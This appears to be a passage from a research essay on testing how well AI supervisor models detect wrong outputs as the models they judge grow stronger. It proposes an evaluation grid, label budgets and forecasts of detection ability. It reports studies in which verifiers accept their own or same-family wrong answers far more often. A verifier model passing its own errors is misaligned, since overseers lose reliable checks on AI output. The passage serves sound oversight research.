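All four judges had less resolution on the stronger generator's answers, and the weaker judges lost a larger share of theirs. This fits the second row better than the first, but two small generators are too few to settle the question. The result is more encouraging than the convergence Zhou and colleagues found with strong generators, because here the best judge kept nearly all of its resolution.

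The grid should include both related and unrelated models. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. In a statistical model that accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had produced it. A verifier that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Their grid contained only wrong answers, so d' cannot be calculated from it.

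*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, found a similar effect within model families. Verifiers that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. This could explain part of the large fall for Qwen2.5-72B, because the stronger generator was another Qwen model and the weaker one was a Llama model. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since nearly all the verifiers in that study missed more of the stronger generators' errors.

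The bad outputs should be errors that each generator actually made, not planted ones. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. Tests with planted errors may therefore overestimate how well the supervisor will do on real work. If the developer plans to train a generator on the supervisor's verdicts, the grid also needs outputs from a generator trained that way.

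Labeling is the main expense, but researchers can test every supervisor on the same labeled outputs. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs from each of five generators, they need 1,000 labels in total. For a supervisor like A, each d' would have a margin of error of about 0.42, so researchers could miss a moderate fall between two neighboring generators, but a trend across all five would be easier to detect.

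A researcher can test whether d' carries over to better models by predicting each supervisor's d' on the newest generator's outputs from the trend among older generators, then measuring it. Repeating this with each new generator would show how large the prediction errors usually are, and so how much safety margin a developer needs before relying on a supervisor to judge a future model.
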